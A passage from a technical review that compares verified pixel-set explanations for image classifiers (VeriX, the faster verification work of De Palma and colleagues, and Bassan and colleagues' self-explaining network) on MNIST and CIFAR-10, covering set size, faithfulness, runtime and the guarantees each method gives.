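On MNIST, VeriX's sets include many black pixels scattered around the digit. Wu and colleagues explain that the network relies on these pixels not being white to rule out other digits. In one example of a 1, they colour the background pixels whose counterfactuals are an 8, a 5 or a 2. Most saliency maps can mark an empty area but don't show which other class it rules out.

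VeriX maps are closely related to gradient maps, although Wu and colleagues don't compare the two. Within a small range, the network is nearly linear, and a pixel can change the predicted class's lead by about ε times the size of its derivative. The pixels with the largest derivatives then form one of the smallest sufficient sets, provided the gradient map uses derivatives of that lead. VeriX in effect adds the cut-off that a gradient map lacks, but its map has no shades, so a reader can't tell which of the marked pixels matter most.

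A map that marks 180.6 of 784 pixels equally has a Gini index of 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 of a map that marks a digit's 150 white pixels. VeriX's maps are therefore not especially concise or coherent. Maps were less scattered for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones, as Carter and colleagues also found with their subsets.

Wu and colleagues suggest using an explanation's size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy it is, because the sensitivity order gave smaller and more sensible maps than random orders. Size is a reasonable way to choose between orders on one image with one classifier, but it can't be used to compare classifiers. Even for a single classifier, pixels 3 and 4 in the example are no more trustworthy than pixels 1 and 4.

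### Larger networks and undecided pixels

Later work has mostly tried to make the proofs faster. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. It reports up to 90% less time on MNIST and, with a better ordering of the pixels, sets that are 38% smaller on traffic signs.

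*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) also reuses work from one question to the next. When a new pixel becomes free, the program starts from the image that came closest to changing the previous prediction and alters only the new pixel. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 10 units, one explanation took 21 seconds, compared with 183 seconds for testing pixels one by one and 65 seconds for halving batches. For a CIFAR-10 network with 50 units per layer, the time fell from 468 to 14 seconds.

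The MNIST sets averaged only 71 pixels, although ε was 0.1, twice the range in VeriX's main experiment. For a given network, a wider range can't shrink the smallest set, so much of the difference in size probably comes from the two networks, which have the same layers but different weights. De Palma and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty that favours sparse weights.

De Palma and colleagues' largest network has seven layers and 230,000 ReLUs. At this scale, the verifier often ran out of time, and the usual procedure put every undecided pixel in the explanation. They instead marked these pixels "unknown" and let them vary in all later verifier queries. This makes the range of possible inputs larger and counterfactuals easier to find. The table shows averages for the first three test images of each dataset.

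| | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure: pixels in the explanation | 452 | 731 |
| Of these, with a counterfactual | 0 | 0 |
| Time per image | 4.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| New procedure: pixels in the explanation | 457 | 733 |
| Of these, with a counterfactual | 207 | 467 |
| Of these, unknown | 249 | 266 |
| Time per image | 74 minutes | 109 minutes |

The full explanations cover 58% of an MNIST image and 72% of a CIFAR-10 image, so they are not very concise. De Palma and colleagues agree that the MNIST explanations are too large to be meaningful. They direct the reader to the pixels with counterfactuals, which they call clearly decisive.

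VeriX with a complete verifier proves that the free pixels cannot change the prediction without the new pixel, so the new pixel must be needed for the change. The new procedure does not guarantee this, because its free pixels include the unknown ones, which nobody has shown to be harmless together. They might be able to change the prediction without the new pixel. Which pixels have counterfactuals also depends on the order of the pixels. With another order on CIFAR-10, the procedure found counterfactuals for 513 pixels instead of 467, in a set of almost the same total size.

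An hour or two for each of three images is still slow, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even this network is small compared with those in many real applications. The network was also trained specifically to be easy to verify. *FAME* (2026) tests its scalability on a residual network for CIFAR-10. It uses abstract interpretation, which calculates limits that are guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies a simpler kind of network, which adds up a separate contribution from each input feature. The paper notes that exact verification of ordinary ReLU networks works only at small to medium scale.

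### A network that selects its own pixels

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the classifier to supply a sufficient set along with its prediction. The network has a second output, which gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the pixels that score at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, each image goes through the network twice. The second time, the pixels in S keep their values and a masking rule changes the others. Training minimises

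prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × sum of the pixel scores

The prediction loss compares the first prediction with the true class. The faithfulness loss is low if the second prediction agrees with the first. The last term keeps the set small, since otherwise the network could always keep the faithfulness loss low by selecting the whole image. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried several values of ξ.

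In the main experiment, the masking rule is an attack on the pixels outside the set. It starts from random values within 0.12 of the originals and uses projected gradient descent to search that range for values that raise the loss. The table compares the resulting sets with those that three other methods found for ordinary networks. Faithfulness here means the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same under such an attack while the set was held fixed.

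| | MNIST: size | MNIST: faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% |
| Carter and colleagues' search | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% |
| Gradient search for a mask | 40.36% | 97.56% | 60.7% | 92.41% |
| Self-explaining network | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% |

The self-explaining network returns its set almost instantly, while Carter and colleagues' search took over three minutes per CIFAR-10 image. The training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.96 points and raised it slightly on MNIST.

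On MNIST, however, the three other methods all kept between 97.5% and 98.1% of the predictions, whether they fixed 2% or 40% of the pixels. This suggests that most predictions would stay the same under the attack even with no pixels fixed. The self-explaining network also has an advantage because it is trained against attacks on nearly the whole image, which is almost the same as adversarial training. Its 11 pixels per digit may reflect the network's resistance to attack more than where it finds its evidence. Repeating the test with 11 random pixels fixed, or with none, would show how much the selected pixels contribute.

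Another of Bassan and colleagues' MNIST tests supports this suspicion. When they set every pixel outside the chosen sets to black, the network trained with attacks kept only 11.82% of its predictions, about what guessing would achieve. The 11 pixels are sufficient only while the rest of the digit remains visible. A network trained with black filling kept 96.52% of its predictions under this test, but its sets covered 23.69% of the image, or about 186 pixels. These larger sets also passed the attack test 98.91% of the time.

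### Four masking rules on CIFAR-10

Bassan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with four masking rules and tested each with its own rule.

| Values of the other pixels | Size of the set | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack within 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% |
| Random within 0.12 | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| Zero | 50.8% | 89.77% |
| Random over the whole range | 50.75% | 15.95% |

The first and third rows show almost the same faithfulness, but one uses an eighth of the image and the other uses half. Explanations in the last two rows are almost the same size, yet one row preserves nine in ten predictions and the other about one in six. Readers therefore can't interpret a result such as "13% of the pixels, 90% faithful" without knowing how the other 87% were treated. Replacement values in deletion tests cause the same problem, but here the rule for treating the remaining pixels also shapes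 the network during training.

The two sets of about 50% should be interpreted with caution. In an MNIST experiment with black filling, Bassan and colleagues reduced ξ towards zero, and the set settled at 50% of the image. They explain that the layers producing the scores hardly changed during training, so the random initial weights selected an arbitrary half of the image, which was probably already sufficient.

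The same may have happened on CIFAR-10, in which case 50.8% doesn't measure how many pixels the network needs. With random filling over the whole range, half of the image was clearly not sufficient, but the set didn't grow. The faithfulness loss seems to have had little influence on the scores there, possibly because the threshold at 0.5 has no useful derivative. NICE's random gates deal with this problem. The formula in Bassan and colleagues' paper doesn't, although their code may.

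Even the 12.99% figure is unstable. When Bassan and colleagues varied only the attack's step size, the average selected set ranged from 7.2% to 19.7% of the image, while faithfulness stayed between 89% and 91%. When they varied the attack's range, ε, the network trained with ε = 0.01 selected 10.2% of the pixels and the one trained with ε = 0.05 selected only 0.91%, although the larger range makes the task harder. The gap between 9.40% and 12.99% in the table could easily come from the training run.

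Bassan and colleagues consider it an advantage that training exposes the network to masked images. But if the masked pixels are set to zero, the network can also learn to predict the class from the outline of the pixels it selects, as with the methods Jethani and colleagues studied.

### Proof and attack

The methods offer different guarantees.

| | Keeping the set fixes the prediction | No pixel can be dropped |
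|---|---|---|
| VeriX, complete verifier that always finishes | Proven | Proven |
| VeriX, incomplete verifier | Proven | Not proven |
| De Palma and colleagues, with unknown pixels | Proven | Not proven |
| Self-explaining network | Tested by attack | Not tested |

A successful attack proves that a set is insufficient, but an attack may also fail because it is too weak. Bassan and colleagues describe ten steps of size 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.1. The range is 0.24 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other. If the worst values lie at the ends of the range and every step goes in the right direction, a pixel gets on average about two thirds of the way from its original value to the worst one. Their table of step sizes lists the same main result under a step size of 5/255, or about 0.02, which would make the attack considerably stronger.

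A faithfulness of 90.43% is also an average over images. The attack changed the prediction for nearly one CIFAR-10 image in ten, and a user who receives a set for a new image has no proof that the same wouldn't happen for that image. They could check that set with a verifier, which takes one query instead of hundreds, but the verifier might well not finish on a network as large as Bassan and colleagues' ResNet18.

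### What a small range leaves out

Even a proof covers only the stated range of pixel changes. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes of 1% to a handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. The network uses some of the pixels to recognise the 0, but no 1% change is large enough to reveal which. A sufficient reason for a small range shows where the prediction is fragile. Learning whether the network needs a stroke requires removing it, because a 5% change leaves the stroke almost as white as before.

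Wu and colleagues let the user choose ε. They colour each pixel of the 0 by how large ε can grow, from 5% up to 100%, before that pixel enters the explanation, and the shape of the digit appears in the result. They reject unlimited changes as the only standard because these can be too coarse to be useful and may include unrealistic images. In their example of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, they compare a 5% change to a difference in brightness caused by the weather. The proof then shows whether such a change could push the estimated position outside the permitted error.

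Bassan and colleagues chose 0.12 because it was large enough to make the task challenging but small enough to avoid badly distorting the images. They accept that no single definition of sufficiency can fully capture a model's internal behaviour, and suggest training with several masking rules at once. Their MNIST results give some reason to start with black filling, the harder rule. Sets trained with it also passed the other tests, while the tiny sets trained with small changes failed when the rest of the digit was removed.
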